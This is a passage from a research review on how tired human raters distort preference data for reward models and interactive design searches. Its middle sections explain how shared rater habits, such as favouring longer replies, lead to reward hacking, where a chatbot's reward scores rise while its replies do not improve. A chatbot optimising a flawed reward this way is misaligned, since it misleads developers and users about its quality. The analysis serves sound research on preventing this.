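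The difficulty of the questions also matters. A respondent asked how many times she sent money last month has to search her memory, with nothing in front of her to show what she has forgotten, while someone choosing between two routes can see both. Comparing long chatbot replies seems to fall somewhere in between. Jeong and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the losses were smaller when the interviewer read out a list. But they did not assign topics to the two kinds of question at random, so the topics may account for some of the difference.

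Answer quality also depends on what a person gains by answering badly. A survey respondent who doesn't mention a loan avoids the follow-up questions about it. In the choice experiments, a careless answer saved only reading time, because another similar choice followed either way. A rater with a thousand words to read saves much more time by skipping the reading than a driver comparing two prices and two travel times. A rating project may therefore give people more reason to satisfice than most of the choice experiments did.

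The freedom to stop probably helps as well. One of the earlier studies that Hess and colleagues reviewed compared postal respondents with online ones, and only the online group got worse. This may be because people can put a paper questionnaire down and return to it later, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. A crowd worker can also leave at any time, but someone being interviewed at home may find it awkward to stop.

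These studies offer little evidence on whether pay also matters. The workers who chose between presidential candidates were all paid the same amount. The workers in Hata and colleagues' experiment had a reason to be more accurate, because the project would otherwise reject their work, but the less accurate ones left instead of trying harder. If people adjust their effort to the reward, as Kurzban and colleagues propose, at least some of these workers should have improved. Perhaps they could not do the task any better.

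Finally, learning can cancel out fatigue. A new rater who gains six percentage points of accuracy from practice and loses six from tiredness will show no change in accuracy. Most of the choice experiments used people who were new to the task, so they may have underestimated the effect of fatigue. The phone respondents had answered the questions many times and had little left to learn, which may be why position still had a clear effect on them. Professional raters are more like the phone respondents, so a team that tests session lengths on newcomers could choose a limit that is too long for its experienced staff.

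### A range for planning

| Task | Length tested | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Web questionnaire (Galesic and Bosnjak) | 10 to 30 minutes | Faster, more uniform and shorter answers near the end, and more blanks |
| Household interview (Jeong and colleagues) | About 2.5 hours | Where there was a clear effect, 10 to 64 per cent fewer items reported for each extra hour |
| Repeated phone interview (Jeong and colleagues) | 30 to 40 minutes | Losses of similar size |
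| Choices among the same nine options (Bradley and Daly) | Up to 16 choices | Consistency fell |
| Choices between journeys (Hess and colleagues) | 8 to 16 choices | No general fall, and a rise in some samples |
| Choices between presidential candidates | 30 choices | A small drop after the first choice, then steady |
| Very long series of choices (an earlier experiment that Hess and colleagues cite) | 96 choices | Consistency rose, then fell |
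| Crowd annotation (Hata and colleagues) | Weeks or months, with freedom to stop | Stable |
| Judging software designs (Ramírez and colleagues) | 9 evaluations in under an hour | Faster answers, with no measure of their quality |

These results support sessions of 15 to 30 queries for short comparisons of familiar things. The first query or two should be practice, since people's answers changed most there. Longer series may be fine, but quality eventually declined in the one experiment here that went far beyond 30 queries.

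None of the people in these studies compared chatbot replies, so the limit of 30 should not be applied directly to that task. At 250 words a minute, a rater on the NVIDIA project would need four minutes to read an average item and two hours to read thirty, not counting the time to write her justifications. After those two hours, she would have been working longer than Jeong and colleagues' respondents had been when they reached the reordered questions.

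For long texts, limiting session time is safer than limiting the number of queries. A session of 30 to 60 minutes allows about 7 to 15 long items, or fewer if raters also write justifications. This limit is a judgment based on related kinds of work, not a measured threshold, and the phone interviews suggest that some people will tire sooner. A team can test the limit in a pilot by showing the same pairs early in the session to some experienced raters and late to others.

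## What tired answers do to a reward model or a search

Even a well-run pilot is unlikely to find a session length at which every answer is careful, so a planner also needs to know how much harm the careless answers do. That depends on how many there are and whether they err in the same direction. Random clicks from tired raters make a real difference between two options look smaller than it is, while a shared habit, such as picking the longer reply, can put the worse option ahead.

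### Adding inattention to the formula

Suppose a tired rater reads most pairs properly and answers the rest without reading them. The probability that she picks the better option is then:

p = (1 − ε)σ(d) + εb

Here ε is the probability that she answers without attending, and d is the true gap between the two options' scores. When she attends, she follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a consistency of 1, so she picks the better option with probability σ(d). When she doesn't attend, she picks it with probability b. For a rater who clicks at random, b is 0.5. For a rater who always picks the longer reply, b is 1 when the longer reply is better and 0 when it is worse.

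An invented session has 300 comparisons in three equal blocks. The rater is attentive throughout the first block, but inattentive for a fifth of the comparisons in the second and half of those in the third. The table shows the share of answers that favour the better option in two versions of this session. In the first, the true gap between the options is always 1.5, and she clicks at random when inattentive. In the second, the true gap is always 0.4, the longer reply is always the worse one, and she picks it whenever she is inattentive.

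| Comparisons | ε | Gap of 1.5, random clicks (b = 0.5) | Gap of 0.4, always the longer reply (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 | 82% | 60% |
| Second 100 | 0.2 | 75% | 48% |
| Third 100 | 0.5 | 66% | 30% |
| All 300 | 0.23 on average | 74% | 46% |
| Gap estimated from all 300 | | 1.06 | −0.16 |

The last row gives the estimate an analyst would get by pooling all the answers and assuming the rater was attentive throughout. The estimate is ln(p / (1 − p)), which inverts σ to turn a probability back into a gap.

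### Random clicks shrink the gap

Random clicks reduce the estimated gap from 1.5 to 1.06, but the better option stays ahead. It would stay ahead at any level of random inattention below 100 per cent, because when b is 0.5 the formula becomes p − 0.5 = (1 − ε)(σ(d) − 0.5), which is positive whenever the true gap d is positive.

More data would make the analyst surer of the order, but it would not restore the gap. With 300 comparisons, the estimate is 1.06, give or take about 0.26. With 30,000 in the same proportions, it is still 1.06, give or take about 0.03.

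Large gaps shrink most. In the same session, a true gap of 3 would come out as 1.71, and no gap could come out above about 2.02, because a rater who isn't looking picks even a plainly hopeless reply half the time. Lowering β, the other way to represent fatigue, shrinks every gap by the same proportion, so the two versions differ most on easy pairs. A rater who starts getting obvious pairs wrong has probably stopped reading, while one who errs only on close pairs may just be reading less carefully.

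Random clicks can distort comparisons between topics if the topics aren't in random order. Suppose a project always puts coding questions in the first block and medical questions in the third, and the true gap is 1.5 for both. The estimated gap would be 1.5 for coding but 0.66 for medicine. The reward model would score good medical replies too low, even though the raters had no bias against them. Shuffling the questions spreads the error evenly across topics.

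### A shared habit can reverse the order

When the inattentive rater always picks the longer, worse reply, the analyst measures a gap of −0.16 instead of the true 0.4. The analyst then concludes that the worse reply is slightly better, even though the rater never preferred it when she was paying attention.

The habit also distorts pairs in which the longer reply is better. For these pairs, b is 1, and a true gap of 0.4 comes out as 0.81. Long replies gain in both cases, so a reward model trained on such answers can learn to reward length itself.

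Close pairs are the easiest to reverse. If inattentive raters always choose the worse option, the order flips once ε exceeds 1 − 1/(2σ(d)). That threshold is about 5 per cent for a true gap d of 0.1, 16 per cent for a gap of 0.4 and 39 per cent for a gap of 1.5. At 50 per cent, the order flips however large the gap is.

Collecting more answers of this kind makes the wrong result more likely. With 300 comparisons, the worse reply wins the majority about nine times in ten. With 3,000, it wins almost every time, and the analyst has a narrow margin of error around the wrong conclusion. Adding raters helps only if their habits differ, because one person's bias toward long replies may then offset another's bias toward short ones.

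A project can make some habits harmless by shuffling the options. The Danish travellers who picked the option on the left at their first choice shared a strong habit, but if software places the better option on the left half the time, that habit becomes random noise, with b equal to 0.5. Shuffling can't do this for a habit of choosing by length, because a reply's length is the same on either side of the screen.

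### From the reward model to the chatbot

Teams usually test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with human answers held out from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test can't reveal a bias if the same group of raters supplied the test answers. In the invented session with the longer reply, a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would agree with 46 per cent of the answers. One that had learned the raters' habit would agree with 54 per cent, so the team would choose the wrong model.

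When developers train the chatbot against the reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot they started with, since a reward model is only reliable for replies somewhat like those it was trained on. In the ideal result, each reply's new probability is proportional to:

starting probability × exp(score / λ)

The penalty's strength is λ. When λ is small, the chatbot can move a long way towards whatever scores best.

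Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give the better reply or the longer, worse one, and λ is 0.1. With the true gap of 0.4, training would make it give the better reply about 55 times as often as the worse one. With the estimated gap of −0.16, it would give the worse reply about five times as often as the better one. If λ were 1, it would give the better reply only about 1.5 times as often with the true gap, and the worse reply about 1.2 times as often with the estimated gap. A stronger penalty therefore reduces both the damage from a bad reward model and the benefit of a good one.

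Real training seldom reaches this ideal result, and a reward model that learns from thousands of different pairs will not fit any one kind exactly. The error is still in the same direction, however. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the same sequence, in which reward models memorise mistaken patterns in people's answers and later training amplifies them. This leads to reward hacking, where the chatbot's scores rise but its replies do not improve.

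The team may not notice while this is happening. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments by Gao and colleagues, who used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The score from the reward model used in training kept rising after the stand-in's score began to fall. A developer who watched only the training score would have thought the chatbot was still improving.

Shared biases occur in real preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. That bias may be unrelated to fatigue, but a reward model would learn a bias caused by fatigue in the same way.

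### Could strain give raters a shared bias?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who work for long periods under stressful conditions or with distressing material, such as conversations about abuse or self-harm, may come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and validate the user's feelings without reservation. A chatbot trained on their answers might then do the same, even where a counsellor would gently redirect the conversation.

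In their calculation, if a fraction f of the answers come from raters in the altered state, and that state changes the probability of a choice by δ, the pooled probability changes by fδ. The inattention formula is the special case with f = ε and δ = b − σ(d). In one of their examples, the probability shifts by 15 percentage points for a fifth of the answers. This moves an evenly matched pair from 50 to 53 per cent, which gives a gap of 0.12 in the reward model. With λ at 0.1, even this small gap would multiply the odds of the favoured reply by 3.3.

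They also consider raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material. These raters' answers may be correlated, so each additional person contributes less new information. In the example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The standard survey formula divides the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the estimates less precise without increasing the bias, and a team that treated the answers as 1,000 independent opinions would be far too confident in its estimates.

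All of these numbers are illustrative, not measured. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers look at violent or abusive material. They found little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot replies. Distress is also different from the tiredness that comes from reading a hundred ordinary conversations. If this tiredness also pushed people's preferences in one direction, the same calculation would apply, but their argument gives no particular reason to expect it to make people prefer comforting replies.

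The researchers plan to start with a pilot study of chatbots. They would give 200 prompts to three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model, and collect five replies to each prompt. The prompts would be split equally among traumatic events, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. The researchers would then measure features such as how early each reply offers validation and how much of it suggests ways of coping. The results could show whether these measurements are reliable and whether the comforting style is concentrated in distressing conversations, but not that the raters' state caused the style, because companies may build a warm tone on purpose and the training stages also differ in their data.

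A direct test would need each rater's answers over time, which companies rarely publish. The hypothesis would gain support if a rater's preference for validating replies grew with her exposure, after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions, and lose support if it stayed stable. Even a confirmed bias might not reach the finished chatbot, because later training with other raters could dilute it.

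### Experiments that add errors on purpose

To test how well a method copes with bad answers, many researchers take answers they treat as correct and corrupt some of them. These experiments measure how much damage a known kind of error does, but not how often tired people make that error.

An early benchmark for this, *B-Pref* (2021), was designed for systems that learn a task by having a teacher compare short clips of their behaviour. The teacher is simulated. Since the environment supplies a true reward for every moment of a clip, the program knows which clip is better and can make the teacher err in chosen ways. *RIME* (2024), which uses the same teachers, lists them:

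| Simulated teacher | What it does | Possible counterpart in a tired rater |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward | None, since she makes no mistakes |
| Mistake | Reverses the correct answer with a fixed probability | Clicks at random on some pairs |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close | Stops looking for small differences |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are low | Passes over pairs with nothing good in them |
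| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | Judges by the part she saw last |

The counterparts in the last column are interpretations, because B-Pref models human irrationality in general, not fatigue. It also includes a rationality constant that has the same function as β.

The mistake teacher is equivalent to random inattention. A rater who clicks at random on 20 per cent of pairs will be right on half of them by luck, so the effect is the same as reversing 10 per cent of her answers. In the 300 invented comparisons with random clicks, average inattention was 23 per cent, which would be equivalent to reversing just under 12 per cent of the answers.

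The myopic teacher is more dangerous because its bias is consistent. Suppose one clip earns rewards of 5, 1 and 1 in its three moments, and another earns 1, 2 and 3. The first is better, with a total of 7 to the second's 6. A myopic teacher that halves the weight for each step back from the end would score them at 2.75 and 4.25 and prefer the second. It would make the same mistake every time, so asking again would not help. A rater who remembers only the end of each long reply would be similarly biased against replies that put the useful part first.

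More recent experiments often use the random kind of error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes what it calls a standard protocol, in which researchers swap the preferred and rejected replies in a fixed proportion of randomly chosen pairs to represent noisy, subjective or contradictory human answers. But if they swap fewer than half the pairs, the better reply still comes out ahead on average. A method that passes this test works with a weaker signal, but it might still fail when tired raters all favour longer replies.

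*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) adds a more realistic kind of error. It trains on labels that compare two preference pairs and record which pair shows the stronger preference. Besides reversing some labels at a uniform rate, the experiment reverses labels more often when the two preferences are similar in strength. The paper reports that its methods were robust to both kinds of error. People plausibly err most on close comparisons, and tired people perhaps more so. Even with these errors, the correct label is always more likely than the wrong one, so the errors shrink differences without reversing them.

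*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to describing a shared habit. It assumes that a person first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that some outside factor then reverses the recorded answer. The chance of a reversal depends on the content and on how the two replies relate. A bias toward long replies would fit this description, because reversals would be more common in pairs where the longer reply is worse. The paper builds a correction for reversals into training, and such a correction needs enough information to distinguish a reversed answer from an unusual but sincere one.

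*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* likewise argues that errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. It estimates that 125,334 of the 321,600 entries (39 per cent) in HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of human judgments of chatbot replies, are noisy. If inattention caused all of this noise, raters would have had to guess on 78 per cent of the queries, since a random guess is wrong half the time. That is hard to believe, so disagreement or difficulty, rather than fatigue, probably causes much of the noise.

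These simulated errors all depend on the pair or on a fixed rate, not on how many queries the rater has already answered, which is what distinguishes fatigue from other sources of error. A closer simulation would raise ε over each session, give inattentive raters a shared preference for length, and compare the result with the same number of errors scattered at random. Until researchers run such tests, they should not assume that a method reported to be robust to noisy preferences is also robust to tired raters.

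### Small screens and early stops

A single careless choice can matter more in an interactive search than in a large set of ratings, because the program has so few candidates. If a user picks four pictures from a screen of 20, one careless pick supplies a quarter of the material for the next screen.

A tired user can also lose a promising feature by overlooking it. Suppose that one picture in 20 has the feature and that she overlooks any given picture half the time. With 20 pictures, the feature has a 50 per cent chance of disappearing from the search. With 100 pictures, five of which have it, the chance falls to about 3 per cent if she overlooks each one independently. The program might produce the feature again by chance, or she might go back to an earlier screen if the software allows it. Otherwise, the search continues without it, and she may never know what she missed. Showing more pictures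 reduces this risk, but she would have to look at all of them.

In an interactive search, the user also decides when to stop. A rater on a fixed shift keeps answering when she is tired, but someone evolving a design can settle for one on the eighth screen and quit. The search then ends early with a worse result than she might have reached, even if every choice she made was sound. An analyst who looked only for inconsistent answers would therefore miss the main effect of fatigue.

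According to Takagi, evolutionary methods tend to make good progress in their first generations, and a few generations are often enough when many different designs would please the user. A user who stops at screen 8 instead of screen 15 may then lose little. She loses more when the best designs lie far from the starting point, as with the Picbreeder skull, which took 74 generations.

### When the user's target moves

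A search can also go wrong because the user's idea of a good design changes. Suppose someone evolving a stool design starts out wanting a seat about 45 centimetres high, and each generation moves the designs a quarter of the way towards the height she currently favours.

If her ideal stays at 45 but her choices miss it at random, typically by 4 centimetres, the errors partly cancel from one generation to the next, and the designs typically end up about 1.5 centimetres off. If she instead chooses precisely but her ideal rises by 1 centimetre per generation, then after 20 generations it has reached 65 and the designs are at about 61. These errors don't cancel, because they are all in the same direction.

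Whether this is a failure depends on why her ideal moved. If she realised along the way that she wanted a bar stool, the search is only 4 centimetres from her new ideal. Woolley and Stanley value this kind of discovery. But if she began picking tall stools because she was tired and they stood out at a glance, the design is 16 centimetres from what she would have chosen when fresh. The program cannot distinguish the two cases from her choices.

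Real searches may follow a moving target less well than this example suggests. As the designs on screen grow more alike, the user has fewer alternatives and can't change the search's direction until the program produces something different.

Takagi observes that users often rate designs relative to the others on the same screen, not on a fixed scale. A stool rated 3 out of 5 on the fifteenth screen may be better than one rated 5 on the second. Relative ratings do little harm when a program only compares designs from one screen, but they cause trouble when it pools ratings from different generations, for example to train a surrogate model.

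### Does noise hardly matter to a search?

People rate the same picture or sound differently at different times, but Takagi's survey reports that evolutionary search tolerates noise well. In simulations, fluctuations measured in real people's ratings had little effect on how the search converged. If this holds generally, planners of interactive searches could worry less about tired judgments and more about users giving up.

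The claim rests on three papers from Takagi's group. One of them, *Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation* (Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki, 1996), is mainly about easier ways for people to enter ratings. The group also simulated the error that comes from rounding ratings to a coarse scale. According to the Japanese version of Takagi's survey, rounding slowed the search noticeably only after several tens of generations or more than 100. Users rarely go beyond 20 generations, so they would usually stop before rounding made a noticeable difference.

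Takagi attributes this tolerance mainly to the search having a broad goal. Two designs that a user can't tell apart are equally good to her, so the search only has to reach an area, not an exact point. He gives the example of designing the next model of a family car, where several different shapes could convey the right impression. A picture of a crime suspect has to match one particular face, so noise that would only move a car design within the acceptable area could spoil the likeness.

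The claim also depends on the kind of error. Takagi describes people whose ratings fluctuate even though they keep the same scale in mind and try to judge consistently. Their errors are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so they partly cancel, as they did for the stool with a fixed ideal height. This description does not cover someone whose standard drifts. The survey also does not report whether the people whose fluctuations the group measured were tired, so it is unclear whether the simulations included the larger errors one might expect at the end of a long session.

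Takagi's claim seems reasonable for short searches with a broad goal and a user who still knows what she wants. A designer exploring general shapes for a lamp can probably make some careless clicks without harming the result. The claim doesn't apply to a long hearing aid fitting if the user gradually starts to prefer louder settings as she tires. She would need to rest and then compare the final setting with an early one, because searching further while tired would not reveal the change in her preference.

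## Asking fewer and easier questions

Rest would help the hearing aid user, but she would need less of it if the fitting took fewer judgments. According to Lustosa and colleagues, Takagi named two ways to reduce fatigue: fewer interactions and fewer questions in each. A third is to make each question easier. Together they give a simple formula:

total effort = interactions × questions per interaction × effort per question

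An interaction is one exchange between the program and the person, such as a screen of pictures. A user who judges 15 screens of 20 pictures, at three seconds per picture, works for 15 minutes. Halving any of these three numbers would save her seven and a half minutes if the other two stayed the same, but often they don't. If the program shows ten pictures per screen, she may need more screens, and if it asks easier questions, it may learn so little from each that it has to ask twice as many. It is therefore fairer to compare how much effort the user needs to put in for the program to learn a given amount.

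### Ratings, choices, rankings and sliders

A yes-or-no answer provides one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. The table gives the most bits that one answer can provide, assuming that all answers are equally likely and the person makes no mistakes.

| Question | What the person looks at | Most information (bits) | Comparisons it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one option on five levels | 1 option | 2.3 | None directly |
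| Choose between two | 2 options | 1 | 1 |
| Pick the best of four | 4 options | 2 | 3 |
| Rank four | 4 options | 4.6 | 6 |
| Set a slider with 20 positions | 1 option as it changes | 4.3 | 19 |

Ratings can provide a lot of information for little effort, but only if the person's scale stays fixed. If she rates each design relative to the others on the screen, as Takagi observed, she may prefer a design she rated 3 on one screen to a design she rated 5 on another.

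Rankings seem most useful when reading is most of the work. On the NVIDIA project, a rater reads about 6,000 characters to compare two replies. Ranking four replies to the same conversation would mean reading about 9,400 characters, because she reads the conversation only once. She could provide up to 4.6 times as much information for 56 per cent more reading. But she would have to keep four long replies in mind, and misjudging one of them could spoil three of the six pairwise comparisons.

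Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested such trade-offs on 360 people recruited online. Each person used one of six question forms to guide a program that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. The program chose what to show by Bayesian optimisation, a search that keeps a statistical estimate of how good each possible setting is and updates it after every answer. Its choices in the first four rounds were close to random. After that, people could stop when they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds in total.

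Rating a single result on a slider did worst. People needed more rounds than with pairs and took longer per item, and Ou and colleagues advise against using it for this kind of search. Ranking several results took longer per round than choosing between two. Ou and colleagues had hoped that a better search would make up for this, but people needed about as many rounds as with pairs, so the total effort rose. They recommend pairs for quick decisions.

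Overall, Ou and colleagues favoured a hybrid in which people dragged several results into slots labelled from "Terrible" to "Excellent", which recorded both the order of the results and the distances between them. The evidence for it is weaker than their recommendation suggests. In the photograph task, the program's estimate of how much people liked the results was higher with the hybrid than with pairs or plain rankings. Ou and colleagues claim the same for the text task, but in their statistics pairs scored higher there, and the hybrid did not clearly differ from the other rankings. People were not significantly more satisfied with the hybrid than with pairs in either task.

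The study also provides little evidence about tired people. Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 participants and kept 360. They excluded, among others, people who spent less than three seconds per round on summaries or less than one second on photographs. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it removes the people most likely to be satisficing. Even if a hybrid works well for attentive volunteers, tired raters might stop filling it in properly sooner than they would other kinds of question.

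All six forms let people answer "I don't know", and some also allowed ties. In the text task, people used "I don't know" more often when the ranking did not allow ties, so some of these answers may have meant "equal". The two answers should not be merged, because "equal" is evidence that the gap between the options is small, while "I don't know" may mean that the person has no opinion or has not understood them. In this study, the program discarded both kinds of answer for pairs and rankings, which wasted the effort people had put into giving them.

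An "equal" button still seems sensible for close pairs. Without it, the rater has to guess or fall back on a habit such as picking the longer reply. But a satisficing rater can press it to avoid comparing the replies carefully.

### How much a slider can replace

The last row of the table looks attractive, and *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues, 2020) builds a method around it. In its simplest form, the program fixes every setting of a design except one, and the person adjusts that one with a slider until the result looks best. The method treats the chosen position as evidence that the person prefers it to every other position on the slider.

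In simulations on test problems with 2 to 20 settings, Mikkola and colleagues found that sliders did much better than pairwise comparisons. Even randomly chosen slider questions did better than carefully chosen pairs. In one test with two settings, the first few slider questions gave a better answer than 2,000 random comparisons.

The simulated user finds the best slider position at once, but a real person might try ten positions and compare each with the last. The method would count all of that as one question. Mikkola and colleagues say that sliders considerably reduce the user's workload, but they did not measure workload. They also cite earlier work by Koyama and colleagues, who used sliders for visual design and counted only two comparisons per slider because adding more brought no significant improvement. Counting every position as a separate comparison may therefore overstate how much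 information a person's answer gives.

Mikkola and colleagues also had three people use the method to place a camphor molecule on a copper surface. The molecule had six settings, three for its position and three for its rotation, and each session had 24 slider questions. A computer then refined the placements and calculated their energy, where lower means more stable. The two experts' placements had energies between −1.01 and −1.03 electronvolts, and the non-expert's had about −0.77. Those from a program that answered at random were between −0.64 and −0.96.

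Both experts already knew the solution, so the experiment suggests that 24 slider answers can convey what an expert knows about six settings. It is not evidence that answering them is less tiring than comparing pairs. Some settings were harder to judge than others. All three people placed the molecule too high above the surface, apparently because height was difficult to see on the screen.

Sliders suit settings such as colour or seat height, where the person sees the result change as she moves the control. They are of little use for comparing two finished essays, because there is no single setting to adjust.

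### Choosing the most informative question

Some questions are more informative than others, whatever their form. In active querying, a program uses the answers so far to choose the next question. It starts with several possible descriptions of the person's preferences and a probability for each. For every candidate question, it predicts how the person would answer under each description. It then asks the question whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about those preferences, updates the probabilities and repeats.

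Suppose a program is helping someone choose a chair. She may care mainly about comfort or mainly about looks, and at the start both are equally likely.

| Pair | Chance she picks the first if comfort matters most | Chance if looks matter most | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comfortable, plain chair or a hard, handsome one | 95% | 5% | 0.71 |
| A good chair or a broken one | 95% | 95% | 0 |
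| Two nearly identical chairs | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The expected information from her answer, which statisticians call mutual information, is the uncertainty about that answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if her priorities were known. For the first pair, the program gives each option a 50 per cent chance of being picked, so the uncertainty is one bit. Only 0.29 bits would remain if her priorities were known, so her answer provides 0.71 bits on average. If she picks the comfortable chair, the probability that comfort matters most to her rises from 50 to 95 per cent.

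Her answer to the last pair is just as unpredictable, but it is useless because she has no preference between the two options. A program that always asked the question with the least predictable answer could not tell these two pairs apart.

The best question in this example is easy for her, but the questions get harder as the search goes on. Once the program has established that she cares about comfort, it has to find out how much by showing her pairs that nearly balance, such as a slightly more comfortable chair against a somewhat better-looking one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one answer gives about the gap in value between two options is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she picks the better one. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.05 when she picks the better option 95 per cent of the time. A program that ignores her effort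 will therefore move towards the pairs she finds hardest.

An active method that concentrates on close pairs asks harder questions. These take more effort to answer, so asking fewer of them may save less effort than the drop in number suggests. A careless habit shared by respondents also reverses the results for close pairs most easily, so the method would collect most of its data where inattention does the most damage. A rise in errors late in the session may also come from harder questions rather than fatigue.

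### Allowing for the person's ability to answer

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) includes the difficulty of a question in the formula that predicts a person's answer. The model represents each option and the person's ideal as points in space, and the person tends to prefer the option closer to that ideal. In the usual version of this model, answers become more reliable as the options move apart, so a program tends to select pairs of very different options.

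Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people also find very different options hard to compare, because they have little common ground. They therefore assume that the error in a person's judgment of each option grows with its distance from her ideal. With P and Q as the squared distances from her ideal to options p and q, the probability that she picks p becomes:

σ((Q − P) / (s × √(P² + Q²)))

Here s sets the overall level of error. Suppose someone's ideal stool is 47 centimetres high, the program's current estimate is 45, and s is 0.5.

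| Stools offered | Chance she picks the better one |
|---|---|
| 44.8 or 45.2 cm | 63% |
| 43 or 47 cm | 88% |
| 25 or 65 cm | 63% |

She can hardly tell the stools in the first pair apart. In the last pair, both stools are so far from what she wants that she struggles to say which is less bad. Her answer about the middle pair is the most reliable.

To choose a question, the method places two options on either side of its current estimate of her ideal, so that both answers are equally likely. It separates them in the direction where that estimate is most uncertain and looks for a distance that is neither too small nor too large. If the team can only use existing options, such as a fixed set of text summaries, the method looks for the pair that loses the least information.

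Nadagouda and colleagues report tests on synthetic data, text summaries and the tuning of a simulated robot. The idea that very different options are hard to compare is plausible for essays on different subjects, but less so for stools, since most people could probably say at once whether 25 or 65 centimetres is worse. A team could check the idea with little effort by repeating some close, medium and distant pairs in a pilot and seeing which answers people change.

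### Showing a few candidates from a large population

An interactive search can also save the user effort by showing only some of its candidates. In 2007, Quiroz and colleagues applied this idea to the layout of software screens. Their program showed the user a few layouts from a large population, and she picked only the best and the worst. It estimated scores for the layouts she hadn't seen from their similarity to those two. She had to choose only once every few generations. The preliminary study had three participants, too few to establish whether the method reduced fatigue.

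This makes a rare feature less likely to disappear from the search, because the population can stay large while the user looks at only a few candidates. However, many scores are now guesses. A layout may share most of its settings with a rejected one and still have the one difference that would have made the user choose it.

### Halving the candidates

SNEAK, which Lustosa and colleagues developed for software engineering, does not use generations. One of their test cases is a model of how to run a software project, with 128 yes-or-no options and nearly 300 constraints on how they can be combined. Less than 2 per cent of the combinations are valid, but that still leaves millions. Asking an expert about every option would take too long. Lustosa and colleagues cite an earlier project in which panels of experts needed three three-hour meetings to agree on how 10 variables affected 10 examples.

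SNEAK sorts a large collection of valid candidates into groups of similar ones. It then finds the options that best distinguish one group from another and asks the user which she prefers. Each answer removes about half the candidates. After several rounds, an ordinary optimiser chooses from the few that remain.

Halving is efficient because doubling the number of candidates adds only one step. Reducing 10,000 candidates to one takes about 13 halvings, and reducing a million takes 20. Lustosa and Menzies (2021), in *Preference Discovery in Large Product Lines*, describe an earlier version that works the same way. In practice, the search can stop sooner. For example, six halvings reduce 10,000 candidates to about 156, which a computer can compare on cost or speed without asking anyone.

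On the model with 128 options, SNEAK needed about 25 questions. On models with 1,000 variables, it needed about six interactions of four questions each, and its solutions were within 3 per cent of the best in the sample. An earlier interactive method evaluated tens of thousands of examples on the 128-option model, but its solutions were 12 times worse. No person could judge that many examples, so the comparison shows how efficiently the algorithms search, not how people cope with SNEAK's questions.

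A wrong answer also does more harm than in an evolutionary search, where a discarded feature may reappear by chance. If the user has a 5 per cent chance of choosing the wrong half at each step, she has a 26 per cent chance of doing so at least once in six steps. That would eliminate her favourite candidate, although the half she kept may contain something nearly as good.

The most important answers come first, when the respondent is fresh. The first question removes half of the candidates, while the sixth removes only about 1.6 per cent of the original set. A team could further reduce the risk of error by asking the first question twice, in different words, and continuing only if the answers agree.

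### When each question costs more than the last

The effort formula treats the fiftieth question as no more tiring than the first. In *QUIVER*, Burnat (2026) drops this assumption for one kind of question. His method is for designs with several goals, such as a roof that should be cheap and durable. It can have the user choose between two designs or make an indifference adjustment, which means saying how much one feature would have to change for her to like both designs equally. "I'd accept the second roof if it cost £800 less" gives much more information about her priorities than "I prefer the first".

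An adjustment is also harder work than a choice. Burnat cites an experiment by Haidinger and colleagues in which 83 roofing professionals needed about 15 per cent more time and effort to make adjustments. He therefore counts a choice as 1 unit of effort and an adjustment as 1.15. QUIVER can also calculate how a new design would perform, which counts as 5 units. At each step, it takes the action with the largest expected benefit per unit of effort.

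To represent fatigue, Burnat makes the cost of an adjustment rise each time the program uses one:

cost of the next adjustment = c(1 + αn)

Here c is the effort the first adjustment takes, n is the number of adjustments the user has already made, and α determines how quickly she tires. With c = 1.15 and α = 0.05, the first adjustment takes 1.15 units of effort and the twenty-first takes 1.15 × (1 + 0.05 × 20), or 2.30. The first 20 together take about 34 units, compared with 23 if she didn't tire.

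Suppose an adjustment always provides twice as much information as a choice. The program should then ask for adjustments as long as each one takes less than twice as much effort as a choice. The fifteenth adjustment takes 1.96 times as much effort and the sixteenth takes 2.01 times as much, so the program would switch to choices after 15 adjustments.

Burnat tested the rule with simulated users, running each setting five times with a budget of 500 units. Regret in the table is how far the design the program recommends falls short of the best possible one, judged by the user's true priorities.

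| α | Adjustments | Choices | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 60 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 53 | 39 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 47 | 42 | 0.13 |
| 0.15 | 38 | 32 | 0.14 |

As the cost of adjustments rose, QUIVER cut the total number of questions from 159 to 70 and devoted more resources to calculating new designs. The share of questions that were adjustments fell much less, from 62 to about 55 per cent. That share is hard to interpret because adjustments made up only 20 per cent of the questions in Burnat's main results on the same test problem without fatigue, and he does not explain the difference.

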